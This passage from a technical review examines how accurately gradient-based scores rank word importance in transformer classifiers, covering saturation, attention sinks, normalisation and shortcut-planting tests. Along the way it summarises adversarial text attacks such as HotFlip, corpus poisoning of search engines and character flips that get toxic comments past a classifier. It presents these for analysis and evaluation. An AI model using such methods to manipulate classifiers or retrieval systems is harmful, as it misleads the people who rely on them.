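The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how far apart the two words' embeddings are. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models handle badly, points out that Taylor estimates are most accurate close to the starting point, and that earlier swap methods ignore this. In a word-level version of their attack, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.8 are 63% of that length apart. Setting the vector to zero moves it by 100% of its length, and swapping in an unrelated word (a similarity of 0) moves it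 by 141%. If the curvature were the same in every direction, the curvature terms for these three changes would be in the ratio 0.4 to 1 to 2.

Requiring a replacement to be close to the original word also leaves an attacker few choices. When the attack had to meet this limit, leave stop words unchanged and swap words only for others of the same part of speech, it changed the label of just 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier was a small convolutional network, so this result is weak evidence about transformers.

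### Deleting a word also moves the others

The table leaves out deletions because deleting a word shortens the text and moves every later word forward. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat deleting a character as a series of swaps, in which that character and each later one in the word are replaced by the character that follows. They add up the estimates for these swaps and divide by the length of the combined change, so that an edit doesn't score highly just because it involves many swaps. In their model, the shift stops at the end of the word. Applying the same method to the tokens of a 293-token review would turn a deletion near the start into almost 300 swaps, most of them between unrelated words and each adding its own error.

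For a model like BERT, the same deletion is better written as a shift in position vectors, where each later token keeps its embedding and receives the position vector of the place before it. This probably changes the input much less than swapping every word for its neighbour. However, deletion also removes the token from the attention layers, and moving its embedding can't reproduce this. A token with a zero embedding still has a position vector, and other tokens can still attend to it. Gradient times input is therefore at best an estimate of the effect of zeroing a word's embedding, and a deletion score can differ from it even when the curvature is negligible.

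### What the norm measures

The first-order estimate g · d equals the length of g times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between them. For a fixed length of d, the estimate is largest when d points in the same direction as g, and the L2 norm of g describes this worst case. As the previous section explained, the L1 norm describes the worst case when each number in the embedding can move separately.

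Neither the L1 nor the L2 norm of the gradient takes the replacement word into account. Suppose one word has the gradient (3, 0) and its replacement changes the embedding by (0, 2). The first-order estimate of the replacement's effect is 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. A second word has the gradient (1, 1) and its replacement changes the embedding by (1, 1), so the estimate is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. The L2 norms are 3 and 1.41, and the L1 norms are 3 and 2. Both norms rank the first word higher, although its replacement has no first-order effect.

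In a 768-dimensional embedding space, the cosine between a fixed gradient and a random direction is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036. To first order, a random change to a word's embedding therefore typically shifts the classifier's score by less than 4% as much as a change of the same size along the gradient.

There is still a reasonable argument for the norm. If the possible changes to every word pointed in random directions and had the same range of lengths, both the average size of their estimated effects and the largest effect among, say, 50 candidates would be proportional to the L2 norm. An attacker who can choose from many replacements may therefore get a decent ranking from the norm, and Roth and colleagues call it a sound heuristic even though it can't predict the effect of an edit precisely. The argument is weaker for synonyms, which are few and unlikely to point in random directions.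 It's weaker still for masking, where there is only one possible change and the dot product takes almost no extra computation.

### Confidence changes the size of every score

With two labels, s is the score of the label in the loss minus the score of the other label. The first label's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the loss is −ln p. The derivative of the loss with respect to s is −(1 − p), so by the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the gradient of s.

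This confidence factor, 1 − p, changes the size of the words' scores but not their ranking. It is 0.4 at p = 0.6 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, forty times smaller.

Suppose the gradient of s with respect to a word's embedding has length 2 in each of two reviews. If the classifier is 60% sure of the first review and 99% sure of the second, the word's loss-gradient norms are 0.8 and 0.02, so it passes a fixed threshold of 0.1 only in the first. To pass, a word needs a gradient of s of length at least 0.25 in the first review and 10 in the second. Whether a word passes a fixed threshold on loss gradients therefore depends on the classifier's uncertainty as well as the word's importance. Dividing each score by the sum, maximum or mean of the scores in its text removes this scaling by uncertainty, as does differentiating s instead of the loss.

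The factor could help or hurt a detector of manipulated text. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes may leave the classifier unsure, and the resulting large gradients would help a detector that uses raw scores, as GPS does. But the classifier can also be confident in the new label. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a story about Soweto from 57% "World" to 95% "Sci/Tech". One minus the predicted label's probability fell from 0.43 to 0.05, so the altered text could easily have smaller gradients than the original. The same would be true of a backdoor trigger that makes the classifier almost certain.

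The factor also makes first-order estimates too small on confident texts. At p = 0.99, s is about 4.6. If an edit lowers s by 4, the predicted rise in the loss is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. But p falls to 0.64 and the loss rises by 0.43, more than ten times the estimate, even though s changed exactly as predicted.

*TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by using the gap between the original label's score and the highest other score as its attack loss, instead of cross-entropy. Its stated reason is that the gap shows directly whether an attack has succeeded, so the program can focus on making the text fluent once the label has changed. But the gradient of the gap also has no confidence factor, which seems like a good reason to prefer it for comparing texts too.

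With three or more labels, confidence can also change the order of the words, because each competing label's score affects the loss at a rate equal to that label's probability. For example, suppose a news classifier gives a story 90% for "World", 8% for "Business" and 2% for "Sports". The word "bank" affects only the "Business" score, with a gradient of length 2, and "match" affects only the "Sports" score, with a gradient of length 5. The gradient norm scores for the "World" loss are 0.08 × 2 = 0.16 for "bank" and 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 for "match". If other words in the story swapped the "Business" and "Sports" probabilities, the scores would be 0.04 and 0.40, and "match" would come first.

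The alternatives to the loss give different results here too. With the original probabilities, the gap between "World" and its strongest competitor gives "bank" a score of 2 and "match" a score of 0. The gradient of the "World" score alone is zero for both words, although either could change the label.

### Saturation and redundant words

The first section mentioned a review that calls a film both "flawless" and "a masterpiece", where either word is enough for a positive label. In a simple model of this case, each word's embedding is a single number, a for "flawless" and b for "masterpiece", and the positive score is 4 tanh(a + b). The tanh function rises steeply around zero and saturates, or flattens out, as it approaches 1. With a = b = 1.5, the score is 3.98 out of a possible 4, and the gradient for each word is only 0.04.

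| Edit | Predicted drop in score | True drop |
|---|---|---|
| set one word to zero | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| set both words to zero | 0.12 | 3.98 |

The estimate is about 6 times too small for one word and more than 30 times too small for both. The gradient is correct, but it measures only the slope at this point, where the function is almost flat, and the function becomes steep further away.

Saturation can also rank the wrong word first. Suppose the text also contains "pleasant", a mildly positive word with an embedding of c = 3 that contributes 0.1c to the score. Its gradient is 0.1, so it ranks above the two strong words under both the gradient norm and gradient times input. Setting c to zero lowers the score by only 0.3, compared with 0.36 for either strong word.

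Measuring the effect of removing each word separately ranks the three words better, but it misses most of the combined effect of "flawless" and "masterpiece". Their separate drops add up to 0.72, while removing both produces a drop of 3.98, because the words are redundant and each makes up for the loss of the other. Roth and colleagues list two assumptions behind gradient scores, that the loss is close to linear and that the rest of the text stays fixed while one word changes. They suspect that neither holds in most cases, though gradient-based attacks usually succeed anyway.

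One reason may be that some attacks compute a new gradient after every edit. Once "flawless" is gone, the gradient for "masterpiece" rises from 0.04 to 0.72, and the predicted drop from removing "masterpiece" rises from 0.06 to 1.08. That is still well below the true drop of 3.62, but large enough to notice. HotFlip works this way, adding up estimates that it computes from the current text before each change. A program that ranks the words only once, on the original text, can't update its estimates like this.

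### Integrated gradients

In 2017, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients, which deals with saturation more directly. It starts from a baseline input meant to contain no information, often a text whose embeddings are all zero. It then moves every embedding along a straight line from the baseline to its real value, computes the gradient at points along the way and averages these gradients. Finally, it multiplies the average by the difference between the real embedding and the baseline.

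In the example with zero baselines, the line passes through the steep part of the tanh function, so the average gradient for "flawless" is 1.33 instead of 0.04. Multiplying by 1.5 gives a score of 1.99. "Masterpiece" also scores 1.99 and "pleasant" scores 0.3, so the order is now sensible. The three scores add up to 4.28, which is exactly the difference between the full text's score and the baseline's. This holds for any smooth function, as long as the program computes the average accurately and adds up the products for each word.

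Integrated gradients scores still don't predict the effect of removing a single word. "Flawless" has a score of 1.99, but removing it alone lowers the classifier's score by only 0.36. The method divides the effect of removing all the words at once among the individual words, so it is more useful for explaining a label than for finding a single word whose removal would change it.

The method takes more computation than a plain gradient because every point on the line needs its own forward and backward pass. Liu and colleagues use 20 points in *Jacobian Scopes*, which takes about 20 times as much computation, equivalent to about 60 forward passes. Deleting each word in turn would take fewer passes for the average Rotten Tomatoes review (27) but many more for the average IMDB review (294).

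The scores also depend on where in each step the gradient is computed. Liu and colleagues compute it at the end of each of the 20 steps. In the tanh example, that would give "flawless" a score of 1.84, which is about 7% too low. Computing it at the middle of each step gives 1.99 with the same number of gradient computations.

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem, because no vector is obviously free of information. Suppose someone uses a mask token with an embedding of 1 instead of the zero vector. The line for the two strong words then runs from 1 to 1.5 and stays in the flat part of the function. Their scores fall to 0.06 each, about the same as with gradient times input, while "pleasant" gets 0.2 and ranks first again.

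Most of the line also consists of inputs that no text could produce. At the first of the 20 points, every embedding is 5% of its normal length. Liu and colleagues examined this on the language model LLaMA-3.2, using a sentence in which "Columbia" should explain the prediction "liberal". Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and fell mostly on the earliest tokens, an effect of the attention layers. Further along the line, the largest values often fell on function words such as "and". "Columbia" had stood out with the plain gradient, but it no longer did in the averaged scores because they gave the early tokens so much weight. This was one sentence in a model that generates text, and a classifier may behave differently, but it shows that integrated gradients can replace one error with another.

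### How accurate the estimate is on real models

The estimate can fail badly in theory, but finding out how often it does takes experiments. The closest recent test for removal is by Zhao and colleagues, who wanted to shorten the written reasoning of language models. They scored each token by how much zeroing its vector at an inner layer lowers the probability of the correct answer. The first-order estimate of this drop is the gradient dotted with the vector.

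They first checked the size of the estimate on eight maths solutions, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. As they shrank a vector towards zero, the median drop in log-probability stayed within about 10% of the prediction overall, closer than the tanh example would suggest. But they included only the quarter of cases with the largest effects, and a median can hide large errors in both directions.

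Their check of the rankings is more relevant to word importance. The estimate and the real intervention agreed on 72% of the tokens in the top 30%, where chance would give 30%, and on 81% of those in the top half, where chance would give 50%. The estimate is clearly informative, but more than a quarter of the tokens it puts in the top 30% are not in the intervention's top 30%. Agreement is probably lower at the input embeddings, because a change there passes through more layers and its effect on the output is likely to be more nonlinear.

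In the same experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained models on reasoning from which they had removed the low-scoring tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school maths, accuracy fell by 2.4% when they chose the tokens with their own score and by 11.9% when they used the L1 norm of the gradient at one late layer. Accuracy fell further with the norm even though it shortened the model's answers less, by 9% compared with 21%. This fits the argument that direction matters, but their score also combines many layers and adds a second measure of importance, so direction may account for only part of the gap.

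Swaps seem harder to predict than removals. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, studied attacks that plant passages in a search engine's collection so that they come up for many queries. They compared the gradient's ranking of possible swaps with their true ranking. The gradient was good at producing a shortlist but bad at identifying the best swap. Its first choice was the best swap only 9% of the time, but the best swap was among its top ten 58% of the time. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, random guessing would almost never manage either.

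Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, found something similar when they changed characters to get toxic comments past a recurrent classifier. Random changes needed 56 flips on average. HotFlip needed 13.8 when it followed one sequence of edits and 4.5 when it kept the ten most promising sequences at each step. Another version used the gradient only to narrow the options and then ran the classifier on many of them. It needed 3.2 flips, but each attack took nearly three times as long.

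Even with a tested shortlist, a series of gradient-guided swaps can get stuck. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, looked for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, another small language model. The success of an existing method that makes one such swap at a time depended strongly on the starting prompt. Their own method finds starting prompts with a gradient-free search, then uses gradient-guided swaps in only about half of its steps and takes new tokens from the language model's own predictions in the rest. These results don't directly measure the gradient estimate's accuracy, because a series of swaps can reach a dead end even if each one was the best available.

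None of these four experiments used a transformer text classifier, so the estimate could be more or less accurate there. Researchers who use the estimate today often don't rely on it alone. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how language models respond to altered text, shortlists the 50 tokens with the largest estimated increase in loss, runs the model on each, and keeps a swap only if the loss actually rises. It picks the positions to change at random, so the gradient helps choose the new token but not the word to replace.

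A ranking of words can use the same two steps, as GPS does when it masks only the 20 words with the largest gradients. On a 293-word review, that takes the equivalent of about 23 forward passes instead of 294. Testing the shortlist corrects the order of the words on it, but can't add a word whose gradient was too small to make the list. In the tanh example, a shortlist of one word would contain only "pleasant", so "flawless" and "masterpiece" would never be tested.

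## How attention and normalisation layers distort the gradient

The errors in the previous section can occur in any nonlinear network. Transformers add others because their attention and normalisation layers change the gradient as it propagates back to the input embeddings. Some of these changes affect the gradient norm score, but the most severe affects only gradient times input.

### Two routes through an attention head

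Each transformer layer contains several parallel attention heads (twelve in BERT-base). A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with every token's key. A softmax turns these attention scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the average of the values using those weights.

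A token therefore affects the output in two ways. Its value vector provides the content the head takes from it, while its key vector affects how much attention it gets and so how much is left for the other tokens.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, study a classifier small enough that its gradient can be written out in full. It has one layer of attention heads, no normalisation, and a final linear step that turns the front marker's output into a score. A positive score means a positive review. For an example with one head and a three-word text, let a be a word's attention weight, u the score the text would get if the head attended only to that word, and f the actual score, which is the average of the u's weighted by the a's. In this example, f is −0.9.

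| Word | a | u | Weight-route rate, a × (u − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.6 | −2 | −0.66 |
| but | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| charming | 0.3 | 1 | 0.57 |

The value-route rate equals a, so raising the u of "dull" by 0.01 raises f by 0.006. The last column is the rate at which f changes with each word's attention score. The word "but" contributes nothing through its value, but giving it more attention would raise f by taking attention away from "dull".

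By the chain rule, the gradient of f with respect to a word's embedding is

a × [v + (u − f) × k]

where v and k are vectors that are the same for every word. The first comes from the value table and the final step, the second from the key table and the marker's query. The attention weight multiplies everything, but the bracket also matters, so a word can get the most attention without having the longest gradient. Lopardo and colleagues show a review in which this happens. Attention put "popular" first, while every gradient score and LIME (a method that fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text) disagreed. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input marked its contribution as negative. A norm can't do that, since it has no sign.

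The formula also shows that the weight route can contribute nothing to the gradient when words are redundant. Suppose "flawless" and "masterpiece" each get half the attention and each have u = 4. Then f is 4, and u − f is zero for both. If one of the two words loses attention, the softmax shifts it to the other and the output stays the same. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. They found cases in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the language model and dataset.

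Self-repair doesn't make the embedding gradient vanish, because the value route still has a rate of 0.5 for each word. Gradient times input along that route gives each word 0.5 × 4 = 2, but deleting either word doesn't change the output, because the other word then gets all the attention. The gradient is therefore too large to predict the effect of a deletion here, whereas it was too small in the previous section's tanh example. Self-repair is most likely to remove the gradient of words that matter mainly by steering attention in the later layers.

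### Gradients flow back along the attention weights

In the lower layers of a real transformer, a token's value can reach every position, and every position's output matters, rather than only the marker's as in the three-word example.

Arrange a head's attention weights in a table A, with one row for each position that attends and one column for each token that it attends to. If V holds the values and Y the outputs, then Y = AV. In the backward pass, the gradient goes through the same table with rows and columns swapped:

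gradient at V = Aᵀ × gradient at Y

The gradient at a token's value vector is a sum over all positions. Each position contributes its incoming gradient, multiplied by the attention it gives to that token. A token that many positions attend to therefore receives gradient from all of them.

Suppose 100 tokens each give half their attention to the same token, and each incoming gradient has length 1. If the incoming gradients all point in the same direction, the gradient at that token's value has length 50. If they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the length is typically about 5. The other 99 tokens receive about half a unit of attention each, so in both cases their gradients are about a hundred times shorter.

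In a BERT classifier that predicts the label from the [CLS] token, only that token's final output affects the loss. In the top layer, gradient therefore reaches the other tokens only through [CLS]'s attention to them. From the next layer down, each token's gradient sums contributions from all positions that attend to it.

### Attention sinks and gradient sinks

Many language models direct a large share of their attention to one token, usually the first, even when it carries little information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Chen, Lin and Yao (March 2026) showed in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that these tokens also receive unusually large gradients.

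They measured four published models with seven to nine billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4) and smaller ones they trained themselves. At the input to each attention block, they compared the length of the first token's gradient with the average length for the next 31 tokens. The median ratio for a model was typically between 10 and 100. Most of the excess came through the values and some through the keys. The queries contributed nothing at the first token, because tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the first token's attention always goes entirely to itself.

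To test the mechanism, Chen and colleagues trained models with an extra step that shrinks short value vectors and the gradients that pass back through them. The step acts mostly on sink tokens, because these tend to have short value vectors. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the median ratio fell from 40.3 to 5.6, although the first token still received as much attention as it did without the step. This supports the explanation that gradients gather along the value route.

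Chen and colleagues' measurements do not show that the first token's gradient norm score is 10 to 100 times too high, because they were taken inside the layers, just after a normalisation step. That step divides a vector by its size, so the backward pass divides the gradient by the same factor, which is very large for sink tokens in these models. Each layer also has a skip connection that carries the gradient past the attention block unchanged. After both effects, the gradient was about as long below most attention blocks as above them. Chen and colleagues also summed gradients over a batch of texts before taking the length. Gradients that agree across texts add up while others cancel, so the ratio in a single text could well be smaller.

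The models also differ from BERT in three important ways. They are causal, meaning each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. They are pre-norm, meaning they normalise a vector before each block, whereas BERT normalises after adding the block's output to the skip connection. They also have a next-word loss at every position, whereas a classifier has one loss for the whole text.

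The identity for the value route also holds in BERT, and BERT often gives much of its attention to the end marker, which meets one condition for a gradient sink. Whether the markers' embeddings get large gradients depends on how the incoming gradients align and how the normalisation layers change them, and measurements on causal models can't settle that. Anyone with white-box access can check a particular classifier by printing the markers' scores.

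Large gradients on the markers would do little harm to a ranking that leaves the markers out. A ranking from a fine-tuned generative model with no start marker may be more vulnerable, because the attention sink is then an ordinary token, as in the models that Chen and colleagues trained. If that token is the first word of a review, its norm score may partly reflect its position.

Attention sinks probably distort gradient times input less than the gradient alone. The gradient with respect to a token's value vector depends on the attention weights and the incoming gradients, not on the vector's size. Multiplying the gradient by the value vector makes the result depend on that size, which is usually small for a sink.

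### Why gradient times input doesn't add up

In a linear model without constant terms, the gradient-times-input scores add up to the output. People who read the scores as shares of the output rely on this property, called conservation. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) showed that attention heads and normalisation layers both break it.

Attention can stop gradient-times-input scores from adding up to the output, because a token's embedding enters the calculation more than once. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with one-number embeddings, 2 and 0, and a third token with embedding 1 supplies the query. Let the attention scores be the products 2 × 1 and 0 × 1, and let each value be the embedding itself. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 1.76. Gradient times input gives the first token 1.76 through its value and another 0.42 through its effect on the weights.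 The second token gets zero, and the third gets 0.42 through its effect on the weights. The total is 2.60, nearly 50% more than the output. Ali and colleagues prove that the excess is twice the covariance between the attention scores and the values, multiplied by the gradient from above. It disappears only if the scores and values are uncorrelated, which is unlikely when both come from the same embeddings.

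Layer normalisation distorts the gradient more than attention does. It subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by the standard deviation, which turns both (3, 1, 2) and (6, 2, 4) into (1.22, −1.22, 0). Since scaling up the input doesn't change the output, the dot product of the gradient and the input is zero. In practice, the layer adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the dot product can be slightly different from zero. With a variance of 1 and a constant of 0.000001, it is about a millionth of what it would be if the divisor were held fixed.

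BERT normalises the sum of the token, position and segment vectors before its first layer, so the gradient's dot product with that sum is practically zero for every token in every text. Gradient times input for the token embedding is therefore practically equal to the combined product for the position and segment vectors, with the sign reversed. The score is still a correct derivative, but it can't be the word's share of the output. Taking the gradient after this first normalisation avoids the problem at the input, but not in later layers.

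To fix this, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants during the backward pass, which in code means blocking gradients through them. The forward pass doesn't change, so neither does the prediction. In the three-token example, the first token then gets 1.76, the others get zero, and the total is correct. However, the scores no longer include the third token's role in directing attention.

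They tested the change on transformer classifiers that started from BERT's embeddings. They began with a text made only of unknown-word tokens, restored the real tokens from the highest score to the lowest, and tracked the probability of the correct label. The table gives the area under the resulting probability curve, where higher is better.

| Score | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Hateful tweets |
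|---|---|---|---|
| random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 |
| gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 |
| attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 |
| normalising factor constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 |
| both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 |

Nearly all of the improvement on the two sets of reviews comes from holding the normalising factor constant. Holding only the attention weights constant made the IMDB result slightly worse. The remedy also adds no computing time, since an explanation took 0.012 seconds on SST-2, compared with 0.017 for ordinary gradient times input. The SST-2 classifier was only 81.3% accurate, which is low for a model of this kind, so the exact gains may differ for more accurate models.

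### What normalisation does to the norm score

These results don't show that the gradient norm score is wrong, because nobody expects norms to add up to the output. Normalisation also affects the norm much less than it affects gradient times input. The layer removes the part of the gradient that points along the input vector and the part that would move all 768 numbers equally. This reduces gradient times input to almost nothing, but if the gradient points in no special direction, losing two directions out of 768 shortens it by only about 0.1%.

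The division by the standard deviation does affect the ranking. Suppose two words have equally long gradients just after BERT's first normalisation, but the summed vector of one has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other 1. Before the normalisation, the first word's gradient is twice as long. This correctly measures sensitivity, since a step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one. But it means that a ranking by norm partly sorts words by how short their vectors are, which has no clear connection with how much the classifier relies on them. Multiplying each norm by the standard deviation of the word's summed vector, or taking the gradient after the first normalisation, would remove the effect.

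Holding the attention weights constant would also change the gradient norm, because the gradient would leave out the embedding's effect on the loss through those weights. The norm would then no longer be the fastest rate at which the loss can rise, which is the main reason for using it. Holding the weights constant is easier to justify if the aim is to divide the output among the words.

### Modified backward passes since 2022

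Ali and colleagues' method is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, with the aim of keeping the total constant. Later researchers objected that ignoring the attention weights loses information. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) instead split the score equally between the attention weights and the values, and derived a rule for passing the attention weights' half back through the softmax.

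They removed tokens from IMDB reviews, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and measured the gap between the two curves on LLaMA 2-7B, where a larger gap is better. Random scores gave −0.01, gradient times input 0.12, integrated gradients 1.23, Ali and colleagues' rules 1.72 and the new rules 2.50. Gradient times input was hardly better than chance on this model, although it had done well on the small classifiers of 2022.

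Edin and colleagues change the gradient in three places. They hold the normalising factor constant, and they halve the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Without the halving, gradient times input would count the input's effect twice. For example, with an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5, the product of query and key is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero removes all 180, but gradient times input gives 360. They also flatten the attention weights in the backward pass, so that redundant words no longer cancel each other's gradients.

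On film reviews, they measured how far Llama-3.2 1B's prediction fell when they removed the words that each method ranked highest. Gradient times input scored 0.34, AttnLRP 0.69 and their own method 0.71. Self-repair is common, but correcting for it with the flattening added little here, as their method still scored 0.68 without it. Leaving out either of the other changes lowered the score to about 0.63.

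The best method depends on the test. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with the effect of deleting one word at a time from SST and IMDB texts, using BERT. Ali and colleagues' rules matched the deletion scores better than AttnLRP did, even though AttnLRP does better when many words are deleted at once. Holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers. The single-word test is more relevant for someone who wants to approximate deletion scores on a BERT-type classifier with less computation.

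You et al. also found a weakness in AttnLRP that ordinary gradients don't have. Its scores can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs. For example, if a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 by starting with 2 and 3, AttnLRP's rule gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it starts with 3 and 4, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The gradients and deletion scores are the same in both cases because the function is the same.

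The rules also have gaps. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions had no rule for the activation functions in each layer's feed-forward part. *Revisiting LRP* adds that existing methods ignore position vectors, which again stops the scores from adding up.

These papers provide strong evidence against plain gradient times input on large transformers. They provide much less evidence about the gradient norm, because Ali, Achtibat, Edin and their colleagues used gradient times input as the plain-gradient baseline in their comparisons.

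### Reading the gradient at a later layer

Another way to avoid distortion in the lower layers is to stop the backward pass before it reaches them. In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, Hou and Castanon (2023) argue that a transformer's lower layers mostly handle word order and syntax, while the higher ones are more specific to the task. A gradient taken halfway up depends only on the layers above that point, so it should contain less irrelevant information about sentence structure.

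Gradients taken at a middle layer are hard to assign to individual words, because attention has already mixed information from several words into each vector. At the final layer's output, this method fails completely for a classifier that reads only the initial [CLS] token, because the gradient at every other position is exactly zero.

To convert a layer's scores into word scores, Hou and Castanon apply the part of the pretrained model that predicts masked tokens to each vector in the layer. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and they keep the probabilities of tokens that occur in the text. Each token's score is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores at all positions, weighted by these probabilities, with negative totals set to zero. The method assumes that the prediction step, which the model learned for its final layer, also works on earlier layers.

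Using RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, they tracked accuracy while hiding tokens from least to most important and revealing them from most to least important. On SST-2, the area under the revealing curve was 0.748 for a random order, 0.797 for scores at the embeddings and 0.867 for scores at layer 7. On news topics, the area rose from 0.853 at the embeddings to 0.895 at layer 6. An estimate of Shapley values, which requires many runs of the model, reached 0.905. The later-layer scores also ranked fewer words high for both positive and negative reviews.

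The gains are large, but some of the improvement may come from the token-prediction step, which the scores at the later layers went through and the scores at the embeddings didn't. The comparison also used the best of the twelve layers for each dataset, and that layer differed between the two, so someone applying the method to a new classifier would need to choose a layer with a similar test. All the scores multiply the gradient by the vector, so part of the advantage may come from passing through fewer normalisation layers, which would help a ranking by norm much less.

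## Tests in which the decisive words are known in advance

The theory in the last two sections favours the gradient norm over gradient times input on transformers. To test this, researchers need texts where they already know which words decide the label. Human annotators can mark the words that justify a label to a reader, but the classifier may have used other words.

One solution is to insert an artificial word into some of the training texts and let that word alone determine their label. This creates a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the task. If the trained classifier follows the shortcut, a faithful ranking should put the inserted word first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of scoring methods, recommends such tests because they give a controlled answer, which human highlights can't. Researchers still have to check that the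 classifier learned the shortcut, because a model may rely on only some of the misleading patterns in its training data (*UNMASK*, 2026).

### Three shortcuts in three datasets

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted words in three binary classification datasets. SST2, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has texts of about 20 tokens, and IMDB reviews are about ten times as long. Toxicity consists of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. They trained BERT-base and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on each dataset.

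They used the artificial tokens "#0" and "#1" in three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: "#0" gives the text label 0, and "#1" gives it label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" sets the label only if another artificial token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first sets the label.

The training data included copies of real texts with the tokens inserted at random positions and the labels changed to fit the rule. These copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, some ordinary texts also contained a single artificial token but kept their original labels, so the presence of an artificial token didn't by itself reveal the label.

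They then tested the classifiers on texts that all contained a shortcut. Classifiers trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, so they had learned the shortcut. Classifiers trained on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing, which shows that nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average, so the models could still do their original task.

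Bastings and colleagues scored the rankings in two ways. Precision is the share of planted tokens ranked first when there is one, or in the top two when there is a pair. Mean rank is how far down the list one has to go, on average, to find all of them. If a ranking puts one token of a pair first and the other fortieth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 40.

### How the methods compared

The first table gives precision averaged over the three datasets. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text, in which the unknown-word token replaced the removed words. Integrated gradients used 1,000 steps and was applied to the model's score before its conversion to a probability. The paper gives results for a random word order only for the LSTM.

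| Precision | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
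| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| random order | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The mean ranks on IMDB, which has the longest texts, show how far down the ranking the missed words were. The best possible mean rank is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the other shortcuts.

| Mean rank, IMDB | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
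|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 22 | 51 |
| L2 norm | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 22 | 50 |
| gradient times input | 106 | 214 | 189 | 1 | 212 | 24 |
| integrated gradients, zero baseline | 105 | 213 | 190 | 1 | 118 | 95 |
| integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 1 | 109 | 83 | 1 | 113 | 89 |
| LIME | 2 | 97 | 56 | 1 | 82 | 40 |
| random order | – | – | – | 120 | 161 | 162 |

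On BERT, the norms found nearly all the planted words. Their lowest precision across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut was 0.87, for the token in context on IMDB. LIME did equally well on single tokens but took about a thousand times as much computation.

On the LSTM, the norms did worse than every method except the random order, and they usually found only one token of a pair. On Toxicity, the L2 norm ranked a single planted token first in only 37% of texts, although the token's mean rank was 2, so it was typically right behind another word. Gradient times input found every planted token in the single-token tests on the LSTM, but its precision on IMDB fell to 0.35 for the token in context, a weakness that single-token tests alone would not have revealed.

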